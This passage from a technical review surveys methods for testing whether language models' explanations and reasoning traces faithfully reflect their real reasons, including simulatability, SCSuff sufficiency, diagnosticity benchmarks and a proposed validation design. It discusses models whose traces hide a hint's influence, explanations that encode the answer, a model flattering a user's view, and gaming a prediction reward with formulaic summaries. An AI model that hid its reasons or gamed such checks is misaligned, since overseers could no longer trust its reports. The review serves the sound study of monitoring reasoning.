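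Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to write explanations of their own behaviour. On new cases, these explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations' specific predictions were often wrong. This result is less favourable than the one from patient and employee records, where the prompt already lists the relevant factors.

Training models to predict the effects of edits worked better, but the researchers found no sign that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. After the same training on data about one model, a second model predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did. This doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, who tested explanations from models without such training.

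### Training for predictable reasoning

If simulatability is a good test, it could also serve as a training goal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model's reasoning trace when it lets a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed version of the question. In one version of the method, the original question contains a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed question doesn't, so the trace should reveal whether the hint affected the answer. If it doesn't, the model rewrites the trace to state the hint's influence and trains on the new version.

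The score is the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share of influences detected} \times (1 - \text{share of false alarms})}$$

It rose by about 35 points in the main comparison. On one dataset, the observer detected 87% of influences, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. In a typical case, a user asked whether eating their husband's doughnut was unacceptable and said they thought it wasn't. Before training, the trace mentioned the user's opinion but justified the same answer by calling the matter minor. After training, the trace first concluded that the act was unacceptable, then stated that the model would change its answer to agree with the user.

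The results were much weaker for other changes to the input. With more varied changes to the question, accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, an observer who saw only the answers also improved, so the gain there came from more predictable answers rather than more informative reasoning. Hints against an answer also remained difficult, with the G-mean rising only from 53 to 57. All the answers were single tokens, such as "A" or "B".

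Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between changing a model's self-descriptions to fit its behaviour and changing its behaviour to fit its self-descriptions. A reward for successful prediction can encourage either. In the doughnut case, the model may have learned to report how it was already deciding, or to decide the way the rewritten traces described. The new trace could be faithful in both cases, but only in the first would it help explain what the model did before training.

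A model would have an easier way to earn the reward when generating text. If developers trained it on the precision of atomic units, it could learn to write summaries to a fixed formula and explain each one by stating the formula. Observers would predict the units almost perfectly, but users might get worse summaries.

### Does prediction show faithfulness?

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. That seems right for explanations that state a general rule. Suppose a model writes that it always prefers official reports to politicians' remarks. If it then repeatedly accepts a politician's account of what caused a closure over a conflicting official report, the stated rule is false.

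Many true explanations contain no such general claim. "I took the cause from the second sentence" could be right about the bridge but useless for predicting what the model will write about the pool. A model may also be inconsistent, relying on the report in one case and on background knowledge in the next, so an accurate account of the first case leads to a wrong prediction about the second. Chen and colleagues add that an explanation can be faithful but too complicated to use. For example, the full list of a model's parameters determines its behaviour, but nobody could predict an answer by reading it.

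Good predictions can also come from a false explanation. A summariser might choose sentences mainly because they come first in the article, but generate the explanation that it chooses those describing the key event. News articles usually begin with the key event, so observers using that explanation would nearly always predict the summaries correctly. A tester could expose the mistake by moving the key event to the last paragraph, but only if they already suspected that position mattered.

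In their study with volunteers, Hong and Roth note that an explanation can improve predictions even if it is a justification the model made up afterwards. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, not as an account of the model's internal computation. Under that definition, correct predictions about which edits would change the answer are direct evidence for the explanation "I relied on the inspection report". But these predictions, like the tests that edit the input, can't show whether the model weighed its sources.

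## Replacing the mask with inputs the model imagines

If an explanation fully accounts for an answer, any other input that fits the explanation should produce the same answer. ERASER's sufficiency score tests this for highlighted words by deleting all the others, but a tester can't do that when the explanation is prose. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) defines sufficiency for any kind of explanation and has the model write other inputs that fit the explanation.

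They object that hint tests find only the failures someone thought to look for, and that CC-SHAP and similar methods don't directly assess what the explanation says.

### Inputs that share an explanation

Suppose an explanation highlights "cracked cables" in the bridge passage. In the general sense, the highlight is sufficient if the model gives the same answer to other passages with those words in the same place. These can be complete, natural passages, such as one in which the mayor promises quick repairs. Deleting the rest of the text tests the model on only one odd fragment. Pawar and colleagues used a similar method to test whether one detail about an invented client was sufficient. They replaced the other 17 details with "[UNKNOWN]", so the model saw one mostly blank record rather than a range of clients who shared that detail.

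Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, had already defined this kind of sufficiency for classifiers. If $f(x)$ is the label for input $x$, $e(x)$ is the explanation and $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs that occur in practice, the score is

$$m(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\left[f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ applies to } x'\right]$$

For example, a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is that the photograph contains a zebra. The score is the share of all photographs with zebras that get the same label.

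Anyone can check whether a photograph contains a zebra, but it is less clear when a prose explanation applies to a new input. Nguyen and colleagues use the inputs that could have had the same explanation. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives output $y$ for input $x$, and let $D(x' \mid e)$ be the probability of each input $x'$ among those that fit explanation $e$. The condition is then

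$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{x'} D(x' \mid e)\, p(y \mid x')$$

The left side is the model's distribution of answers to the original input, and the right side is its distribution of answers averaged over all the inputs that fit the explanation.

### Sufficient for which inputs?

Someone has to choose the input distribution $D$, and the result can depend on that choice. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if a model's output is not constant given an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution and insufficient under another.

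Two inputs are enough to see why. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both fit the explanation but $p(y \mid x_1) \neq p(y \mid x_2)$ for some output $y$. If the distribution gives $x_2$ a weight of $\lambda$ and $x_1$ the rest, the average differs from the answers to $x_1$ by

$$(1-\lambda)\,p(y \mid x_1) + \lambda\, p(y \mid x_2) - p(y \mid x_1) = \lambda\left[p(y \mid x_2) - p(y \mid x_1)\right]$$

The explanation of the answer to $x_1$ is sufficient only if $x_2$ never occurs ($\lambda = 0$), in which case the difference is zero.

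In the bridge example, the explanation was "I relied on the inspection report, not on the mayor." Suppose the model really does take the cause from the report every time. One tester uses other newspapers' reports of the same closure, and another uses reports of bridge closures in general. These numbers are invented:

| Passage that fits the explanation | Same closure | Closures in general | Answers that give cracked cables |
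|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked cables, mayor warns of traffic | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| Cracked cables, mayor promises repairs | 50% | 10% | 100% |
| Corroded supports, mayor warns of traffic | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| No faults found, mayor warns of traffic | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| **Average share that give cracked cables** | **100%** | **15%** | |

For the original passage, the model always named cracked cables as the cause. The explanation is therefore perfectly sufficient for the first tester. It is badly insufficient for the second because it names the source but omits what the source found, although it is true in every row. A low score does not by itself show that the model misreported its reasons, since an insufficient explanation may be accurate but incomplete.

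The best distribution depends on what the explanation is for. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that an explanation of an animal classifier could reasonably ignore marsupials if people will use the classifier in North America, but not in Australia. They also split a dataset of people's work, education and income into two populations and compared four explanation methods on consistency, which is how often inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. Anchors, which explains a prediction by listing conditions that the input meets, did best on one population (0.934). SHAP, which scores each feature, did best on the other (0.885).

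### The SCSuff procedure

Detailed explanations rarely occur twice, so a tester may struggle to collect real inputs that share one. In an experiment with film reviews, Dasgupta and colleagues included an explainer that highlighted every word, which gave each review a unique explanation. These explanations were perfectly sufficient by definition, but their estimated score was 0 because no review had another to be compared with. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that more data cannot always solve this problem. They construct two explainers that give the same explanations on any finite sample, although one has a true sufficiency of 1 and the other 0.5.

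Nguyen and colleagues avoid waiting for a second example by having the model write one:

1. The model performs the task on the original input.
2. A second prompt asks the model for an explanation.
3. A third prompt gives the model the explanation and asks for alternative inputs that fit it.
4. The model performs the original task on each alternative input.
5. The tester compares the distribution of the new outputs with that of the original ones.

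Nguyen and colleagues call the property self-consistent sufficiency, because the same model generates the explanation, the alternative inputs and the outputs. They measure it with SCSuff, a score based on information theory. $D$ is the model's own distribution over the inputs that could have led to that explanation.

A model given the explanation "I relied on the inspection report, not on the mayor" might write passages in which inspectors find corrosion, loose bolts or nothing wrong. Its answers would vary, so the explanation would score badly. If the explanation were "The inspection report said the cables had cracked, and no other cause was given", most of the new passages would probably mention cracked cables, and the model's answers would be consistent.

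The procedure also works for closed-book questions, where the input contains nothing useful to mask. If a model explains the answer "Paris" by writing that it knows Paris is the capital of France, the alternative inputs would be other ways of asking for the capital. The answer would presumably stay the same, but mainly because the explanation contains both the question and the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues found that models' explanations were generally insufficient. This criticism is stronger than it would be if someone else had chosen the distribution, because the model wrote the inputs on which its own explanation failed. SCSuff's results agreed with those of targeted tests where those tests could be used. The experiments also confirmed that sufficiency can change with the distribution of inputs.

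Scores were only weakly correlated with a model's size, its accuracy or how varied its outputs were. An earlier abstract of the same work, *Sufficiency is Relative*, reported no correlation. Larger models did better in the 75-model study by Siegel and colleagues, but the two results are compatible, because a larger model may be better at mentioning a word that changed its answer without being any better at writing an explanation that determines the answer.

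The model's hidden states (its internal activations) at the final token also predicted the highest and lowest scores. Developers might therefore be able to flag explanations that are likely to fail without running the whole procedure. This isn't evidence that the model represents the quality of its explanation, because the hidden states also contain information about the input's topic and difficulty, either of which might be enough to predict an extreme score.

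### Inputs chosen by the model under test

The alternative inputs are ordinary text, so the test avoids the strange prompts that masking produces. It also doesn't require a list of suspected biases. However, the result depends on how well the model imagines inputs. Almost any explanation will seem sufficient if the model writes near-copies of the original, and a good explanation will seem insufficient if the inputs don't fit it.

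There is some evidence that models are bad at the related task of changing a description so that their own prediction flips. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on this. The descriptions had only two to four features, so the researchers could run each model on every possible combination and find the smallest change that would have worked.

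With no limit on the size of the change, the models nearly always succeeded, but they changed far more than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to describe a house that it would value above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house possible, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often changed too little, and their average success rate on the income prediction task fell from 97% to 36%. Unstable predictions don't explain these failures, because when the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed changes failed under every wording.

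This evidence is indirect, because SCSuff has the model imagine inputs that keep the explanation true rather than inputs that reverse the prediction. But the same habits could easily distort SCSuff's results. Suppose a model predicts a high price for a house and explains that the house is large. If it then imagines only mansions, it will predict a high price for all of them, and the explanation will seem sufficient even if the model predicts low prices for many ordinary large houses.

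Results from Pawar and colleagues suggest that necessity scores can depend heavily on the replacement text. In the risk task, the factor that models ranked first had a necessity of 0.71 with contrasting replacements, but 0.31 when another passage of the same risk type replaced the original.

One safeguard would be to ask the model to explain its answer to each alternative input, then keep only the inputs for which it gives much the same explanation. Another would be to have a second model write its own set of inputs and report both scores. If the scores differed, the theorem means that both could still be correct, because the explanation might cover the situations one model imagined but not those the other did.

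### Passing without giving the reason

An explanation that repeats the whole input would get a nearly perfect SCSuff score, because only the original input and close variants fit it. The model could do this without identifying any reason. The highlight-everything explainer posed the same problem for Dasgupta and colleagues, but their estimate gave it 0.

Explanations can also give away the answer less obviously. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) studied explanations that predict the output better than their visible content should allow, for instance because the choice of highlighted words encodes the label. They proved that three existing scores, including ROAR, do not rank explanations without this fault above those with it. They developed a score that does, and used it to show that a language model's explanations in a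 sentiment task had the fault even though the prompt told the model to avoid it.

Prose gives a model many more ways to do this. Suppose an explanation of a favourable label mentions only a film's plot, but describes it in cheerful language. When the model writes other reviews to fit this explanation, it may copy its cheerful tone and make them all favourable. The explanation would then seem sufficient, although it never mentioned what the model had relied on.

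An explanation can pass even when it states a good reason that the model didn't use. Suppose the model guesses from the question that the bridge had structural damage, then explains its answer by saying that inspectors had found structural damage. Every passage it imagines will contain such a finding, and it will give the same answer each time, possibly still by guessing. To detect this, the tester would also need passages in which the inspectors found nothing wrong, but the explanation excludes those passages. SCSuff is therefore open to the objection that Parcalabescu and Frank made to earlier tests, that they measure only self-consistency.

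### Sufficient to reach the correct answer

A limit on length would stop an explanation from repeating the whole input. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026), in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, studied how short explanations can be, but they used "sufficient" in a looser sense. They start from a formula for compressing information without losing what matters:

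$$\max_Z\; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

$X$ is the question, $Z$ the explanation and $Y$ the correct answer. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for extra detail. The formula rewards an explanation that reveals the correct answer while repeating little of the question. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak couldn't compute these quantities for commercial models, so they measured length and the probability of the correct answer instead.

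Seven models explained their answers to 2,590 multiple-choice science questions. A small model, Qwen3 1.7B, then read each question with its options and the explanation, and its probability for the correct option was the sufficiency score. The researchers masked option letters and exact copies of the options, although a paraphrase of the answer would remain. They repeated the experiment in Persian. These are some of the scores for full-length explanations:

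| Who wrote the explanation | English | Persian |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80.7% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 87.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.2% | 79.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 86.2% | 71.6% |
| Cohere Command R | 81.8% | 66.1% |

Zahedzadeh and Bahrak report that explanations helped in every case, but two of the Persian scores are below the 72.8% score for no explanation. That baseline is doubtful. Without an explanation, the small model chose the correct Persian option only 47.85% of the time. Whenever it chose a wrong option, the correct one had a probability of at most 50%, so the average probability of the correct option could not exceed 0.4785 + 0.5215 × 0.5, or about 74%. To score 72.8%, the model would have to be almost certain whenever it was right and almost evenly split between the correct option and its choice whenever it was wrong. The researchers may have calculated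 the baseline differently from the other scores.

The models also rewrote their explanations to be 10% to 90% shorter. Scores fell as the explanations got shorter, but only slightly for some models. With English explanations cut by 90%, accuracy stayed above 84% for DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini but fell below 75% for Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.1.

These results are useful to anyone who wants shorter explanations, but they provide little evidence about faithfulness. The score uses the correct answer, not the one the explaining model gave, and a different model reads the explanation. If a model chose a wrong option and accurately reported the mistaken belief behind its choice, its explanation would probably score badly. A textbook explanation unrelated to how the model chose would score well. SCSuff at least compares a model's outputs with its own earlier outputs.

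### Comparing distributions of long answers

Comparing output distributions is simplest when there are few possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{282}$ possible 60-token answers, so a tester has to work with samples.

The tester also needs a measure of how far apart the two sets of answers are. The permutation test from Rauba and colleagues is one option. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses another, the maximum mean discrepancy, to detect whether a company is serving a different version of a model from the one it advertises. If $k$ measures the similarity of two texts, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are answers from one set, and $y'_1$ and $y'_2$ are answers from the other, then

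$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(y_1, y_2)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y'_1, y'_2)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_1, y'_1)]$$

The result is zero if answers are as similar to those in the other set as to those in their own. The similarity measure in that study is based on how many positions differ between two texts, which works well for detecting a modified model. It would work poorly for testing sufficiency, because two paraphrases differ at most positions. If $k$ is instead 1 when two answers make the same claims and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to the sum, over every combination of claims, of the squared difference between the two sets' shares of answers making that combination.

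A comparison with the average can hide large differences between passages. Suppose half of the answers to the original passage give cracked cables as the cause. If the model always gives that cause for half of the imagined passages and never for the others, the average matches exactly, even though no single imagined passage produces the original mix of answers. The tester should therefore report results for each passage as well as the average.

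Small samples also favour the explanation, because it passes when the tester finds no difference, whereas in most audits the tester is trying to find one. Rauba and colleagues warn that two distributions may differ even when a test detects no change. If 10% of the answers to the imagined passages gave a different cause, a sample of 20 would contain none of them about 12% of the time. It would be safer to set a tolerance in advance and collect enough answers to show that the difference falls below it.

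The hardest problem is that a long answer contains many details its explanation isn't meant to account for. If the model imagines a closure on Station Road, its summary will name a different street, day and official, and an explanation could keep all of these the same only by repeating most of the article. The tester has to choose which feature of the answer the explanation should account for, such as whether the stated cause matches the inspection's finding. "I relied on the inspection report" could then be sufficient even for closures in general, because the stated cause would match the report whether it described cracked cables or corroded supports.

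## How to tell whether a faithfulness test works

Different faithfulness tests can give the same explanation very different scores, and nobody can look up the model's true reason to see which score is right. A faithfulness test therefore needs to be tried on outputs whose cause is known, just as doctors try a new blood test on patients whose condition they already know.

### Diagnosticity

Chan and colleagues scored four explanations of the label a classifier gave the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation came last on sufficiency but first on another measure, the share of top-ranked words a tester must delete before the label changes.

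Diagnosticity was their way of deciding which measure to trust. To define it formally, let $u$ and $v$ be two explanations of the same prediction. Write $u \succ v$ if $u$ is more faithful, and $u \succ_F v$ if test $F$ gives $u$ the better score. Then

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

A perfect test has a diagnosticity of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. The definition requires pairs whose true order is known, which is exactly what researchers lack. Chan and colleagues settled for pairs whose order is very likely. For $v$, they gave each word a random score between 0 and 1. For $u$, they used established methods such as LIME and Integrated Gradients, which at least examine the model. Diagnosticity is then roughly the share of pairs in the set $Z$ that the test orders correctly:

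$$D(F) \approx \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v) \in Z} \mathbf{1}\left[u \succ_F v\right]$$

They also proved that if each pair has less than an $\varepsilon$ chance of being in the wrong order, using such pairs shifts the result by at most $\varepsilon$.

With BERT as the classifier, comprehensiveness averaged 76.7% and sufficiency 73.6%. A cruder test, which checks whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the label, averaged only 8.1%. Deleting one word rarely changes a label, so most pairs tied, and a tie counts as a failure. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the test rated random explanations higher in the other 92% of pairs.

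The high scores are also less impressive than they look. One of the supposedly faithful methods scores each word by deleting it and measuring the fall in probability. Comprehensiveness does almost the same thing, so the two should agree even if deletion is misleading. It is also easy to do better than random scores. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), soft comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of 0.529, compared with 0.394 for the ordinary version. That improvement did not reveal that soft scores depend on how many words an explanation keeps, a flaw Huang and Chan later found.

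### Why random prose won't do

Random scores are a fair comparison for real ones because both give a number for each word, but random prose doesn't resemble a real explanation. A test could reject "cables seven the mayor of" because it is ungrammatical, and a fluent paragraph about penguins because it is off topic, without using any information about the model. Such a test would have perfect diagnosticity but would be useless for measuring faithfulness.

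A false explanation has to be fluent, relevant and consistent with the answer, and differ from the true one only in the reason it gives. In the bridge example, "I relied on the mayor's statement" would meet these requirements, but the tester doesn't know that it is false.

### Two models with the same answer

Zaman and Srivastava avoid this problem in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by changing what a model treats as true, so that two versions of it give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose one version treats Berlin as the capital of France and the other treats London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both answer no. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first version but not to the second, though it is just as fluent and relevant as the same explanation with London in place of Berlin.

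Let $\bar{M}$ be the version under test, $\bar{\varepsilon}_i$ the explanation that fits it and $\tilde{\varepsilon}_i$ the explanation that fits the other version. Causal Diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which the test scores the fitting explanation higher:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\left[F_{\bar{M}}(\bar{\varepsilon}_i) > F_{\bar{M}}(\tilde{\varepsilon}_i)\right]$$

There are four tasks:

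- In fact checking, the model answers a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" after one version learns that she is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer.
- In analogies, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to", either because both cities are capitals or only because each is a city in its country.
- In object counting, the model says how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. If an edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape furniture, the answer is still two.
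- In multi-hop reasoning, the model answers a question that depends on several facts, one of which differs between the versions.

In the main experiments, the researchers made the edits by putting the new facts in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves to make sure each one stated the relevant difference. They tried seven tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each cell gives Qwen's score, then Gemma's. CC-SHAP appears twice because it works both on explanations written after the answer and on reasoning traces.

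| Test | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After the answer** | | | | |
| CC-SHAP | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.48, 0.56 |
| Simulatability | 0.01, 0.08 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Inserted word | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| **Reasoning traces** | | | | |
| Early answering | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
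| Filler | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
| Added mistake | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 |

Most of these scores are close to chance or below it. Only paraphrasing stayed above 0.5 throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in just five of eight cases. No test significantly beat chance on multi-hop reasoning. On fact checking, filler had the highest score for Qwen but the lowest of any trace test for Gemma, so a good result with one model is weak evidence that a test will work on another. Scores did not rise consistently with model size, up to 72 billion parameters.

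### Ties and wording

The scores near zero come from tests that only mark an explanation as pass or fail. Zaman and Srivastava compared pass-or-fail and graded versions of the four trace edits, and the graded versions did better every time. The filler test's score on fact checking, for example, rose from 0.008 to 0.824.

Comparing pass-or-fail tests with 0.5 is unfair, however. Suppose such a test ignores the model and passes each explanation independently with probability $p$. It gives the true explanation the higher score only if that one passes and the false one fails, which has probability

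$$p(1-p) \le 0.25$$

The useless test therefore scores at most 0.25, and most pairs tie. Counting each tie as half a success would bring its score back to 0.5. The inserted-word test's score of zero means it never ranked a pair correctly, most likely because it nearly always tied. Graded scores are still better, because an auditor learns almost nothing from a test that ties on nearly every pair.

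The analogy results also have a wording problem, because the faithful explanation is always about cities and the unfaithful one is always about capitals. Paris is a city in France in both versions, so only the version with altered capitals can serve as the model under test. A test that favoured one wording would score near 1 or near 0 even if it detected nothing about faithfulness. This could explain why CC-SHAP scored 0.94 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen.

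The edits to the capitals also seem to have failed. Zaman and Srivastava checked them by measuring which explanation was more predictable to each edited model. The supposedly faithful explanation was nearly always the more predictable one on fact checking, but less than half the time on analogies, so some of the "faithful" labels for analogies may be wrong.

### Labels from human readers

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 individual reasoning traces from four models, on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. The experts marked a trace as unfaithful if it appeared to justify an answer chosen in advance, or if its steps did not connect to each other or to the answer. They agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97.

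The researchers then compared eleven ways of detecting the unfaithful traces. The table shows the range of F1 scores across the four subjects. F1 combines the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful and the share of unfaithful traces that are flagged, with a maximum score of 100.

| Detector | Traces from Llama 3.1 8B | Traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| A language model judging the whole trace | 68 to 79 | 42 to 55 |
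| Added mistake | 48 to 67 | 38 to 44 |
| Random guessing | 35 to 44 | 14 to 35 |

The judge's lead is unsurprising, because the judge and the experts read the same text and looked for similar signs. Neither could see what caused the answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example of unfaithfulness that no reader could catch. Llama 3.1 8B chose option E on an algebra problem, but after a hint pointing to B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint.

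They also found that the labels closely track whether the answer is right. In the released data, 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful had wrong answers (the counts in the original paper give 52%). Using only whether the answer was wrong to detect unfaithful traces gave an AUROC of 0.70. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so it resembles diagnosticity computed on explanations from different questions. No test based on editing traces or measuring their structure did better. The language-model judge scored 0.78 overall, but only 0.68 on wrong answers, where a warning would be most useful.

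A test that removes steps from the trace scored 0.35, which is worse than guessing. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can still work out the same answer when a step is missing, so the test marks its trace as unfaithful. They found the same reversal in traces where a hint had changed the answer, so the human labels are probably not the only cause.

In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) designed tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have computed, so software can label a trace by checking whether it reports those steps. Their benchmark, BonaFide, has 3,066 traces from ten models on 13 tasks. Most tests scored near chance and did worse on longer traces. The best score for whole traces was 0.70, and another test reached 0.59 for individual steps, but neither did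 well across settings. This is the strongest evidence so far that the tests themselves are flawed, because the labels don't depend on edited facts or readers' impressions.

### Gains that don't carry over

If the tests all measured faithfulness, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this using FaithMATE in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They sampled several reasoning traces for each question, scored them with one test, trained the model towards the best-scoring trace, and then applied the other tests.

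Lanham and colleagues introduced four trace edits. Training on one improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other, compared with about 36 if gains and losses were equally likely. But training on added mistakes usually made the paraphrase score worse (8 of 12 cases). An answer should change after a mistake but stay the same after a rewording, so a model that becomes more sensitive to everything in its trace will improve on the mistake test and decline on the paraphrase test.

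Another test changes the model instead of the text, making it "unlearn" the knowledge in one reasoning step and checking whether the answer changes. Training on this score improved the trace-editing scores more consistently, in 47 of 55 cases. But *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that unlearning irrelevant knowledge, or even shuffled words, also produced substantial scores. Part of the score must therefore reflect general damage from the unlearning rather than faithfulness.

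Sun and colleagues say they measured whether the tests agree, not whether they are valid. Even perfect agreement would not show that the tests are valid, because they could share a fault. Both of their datasets were multiple choice, and they say that measuring faithfulness in open-ended tasks is generally underexplored. BonaFide's traces can be long, but none of these studies validates a test on explanations of a generated paragraph.

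### Preferences that researchers chose

A more direct way to know a model's reason is to train the reason into it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters who each make one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, is buying a flat. Each character has random weights between −100 and 100 for five features, such as ceiling height. The models learned from 50 example choices per character and never saw the weights.

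The researchers first estimated the weights that the models actually used by analysing 50 new choices for each character. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 to 0.87. In separate sessions, they then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature. The correlation between the reported weights and the weights in use was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions that had not been trained to use the intended weights, it was only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models were not just guessing what most buyers like. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75 for characters whose weights had not been in those examples.

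This is good evidence that models can report some of their own decision rules, at least as numbers. Unlike the other studies, it also provides a set of explanations whose degree of accuracy is known. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), researchers similarly trained an open model to have preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched those levels.

Without planted preferences, researchers have to infer the reason for a choice from behaviour. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each with four rated attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. A simple statistical model of each language model's past choices predicted 80% of its new ones. The attribute that the statistical model identified as decisive matched the one the language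 model named only 61% of the time. Nobody knows how many mismatches were false reports and how many were errors in the statistical model, which Freedman and Toni do not treat as ground truth.

### A proposal for summaries

The same approach could be used to validate tests for generated text. The design below is a proposal, and all its numbers are invented.

A developer trains two copies of a model to write one-sentence summaries of news items. Copy A includes the cause of an event only if an official report gives it. Copy B includes the cause unless it appears in the last sentence of the news item. The training examples follow these rules but never state them, because a model that had been given the rules could explain itself by repeating them.

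| Where the article gives the cause | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| In an official report, before the last sentence | Included | Included |
| In an official report, in the last sentence | Included | Left out |
| In a mayor's remark, before the last sentence | Left out | Included |
| In a mayor's remark, in the last sentence | Left out | Left out |

The bridge passage belongs in the first row. Both copies write that the city closed the bridge because an inspection found cracked cables, but copy A includes the cause because an official report stated it, while copy B includes it because it didn't come last. Either explanation would be fluent and fit the summary, so a test can't tell from how an explanation sounds whether it is true of the copy that gave it.

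The middle rows show whether the training worked. If copy A included the cause in 95% of summaries for the second row and 5% for the third, it would have learned its rule well. At 60% and 40%, "true" would be a poor description of either explanation. The developer should also check for side effects, such as copy A learning to look for the word "inspection" instead of official reports.

The tester then applies each faithfulness test to both explanations of both copies, over many articles from the first row, and counts ties as half:

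| Test | True explanation wins for copy A | True explanation wins for copy B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always favours the explanation that mentions a report | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Responds to the actual rule | 80% | 74% | 77% |

Using both copies cancels out a preference for one wording, the possible fault in the analogy task. With only copy A, the worthless test would look perfect. Sample size also matters, because with 200 pairs, a test that chose at random would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time.

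Some existing tests would probably fail. Deleting the inspection sentence removes the cause from both copies' summaries, so a deletion test would support the explanation about the report even for copy B. Moving that sentence to the end of the passage would distinguish the copies, because copy A would still include the cause and copy B would drop it. Counterfactual simulatability should work if the new articles include the middle rows, but if every new article resembled typical news, with an official cause near the top, both explanations would predict the summaries equally well.

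A planted rule is much more clear-cut than whatever normally shapes a summary, so passing this trial would be weaker evidence than failing it. Angdembay and colleagues found a related problem when they trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity to recognise unfaithful traces. Classifiers trained on examples from models told to answer first and justify the answer afterwards did not recognise the traces that experts had called unfaithful. Training on examples in which a hint had changed the answer worked better, at least for some models. Rules learned from examples seem closer to natural causes than instructions to behave unfaithfully, but that also needs checking. The developer could make the trial harder by training the model to follow rules that hold only 70% of the time, or that combine two considerations.

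### Conditions for a sound test

The evidence suggests that a test of explanations of free text should meet five conditions. First, the tester should state the target, which is the feature of the output that the explanation should account for and what would count as getting it right. In the proposal, the feature is whether the summary gives the cause. Without a stated target, results depend on the measuring tool. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to one set of hint-influenced traces and concluded that a single faithfulness rate is not an objective property of a model. The tester should also specify in advance which direction the result should go. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, every proposed measure detected a significant difference between two models whose order was known from other evidence, but one measure reversed that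 order.

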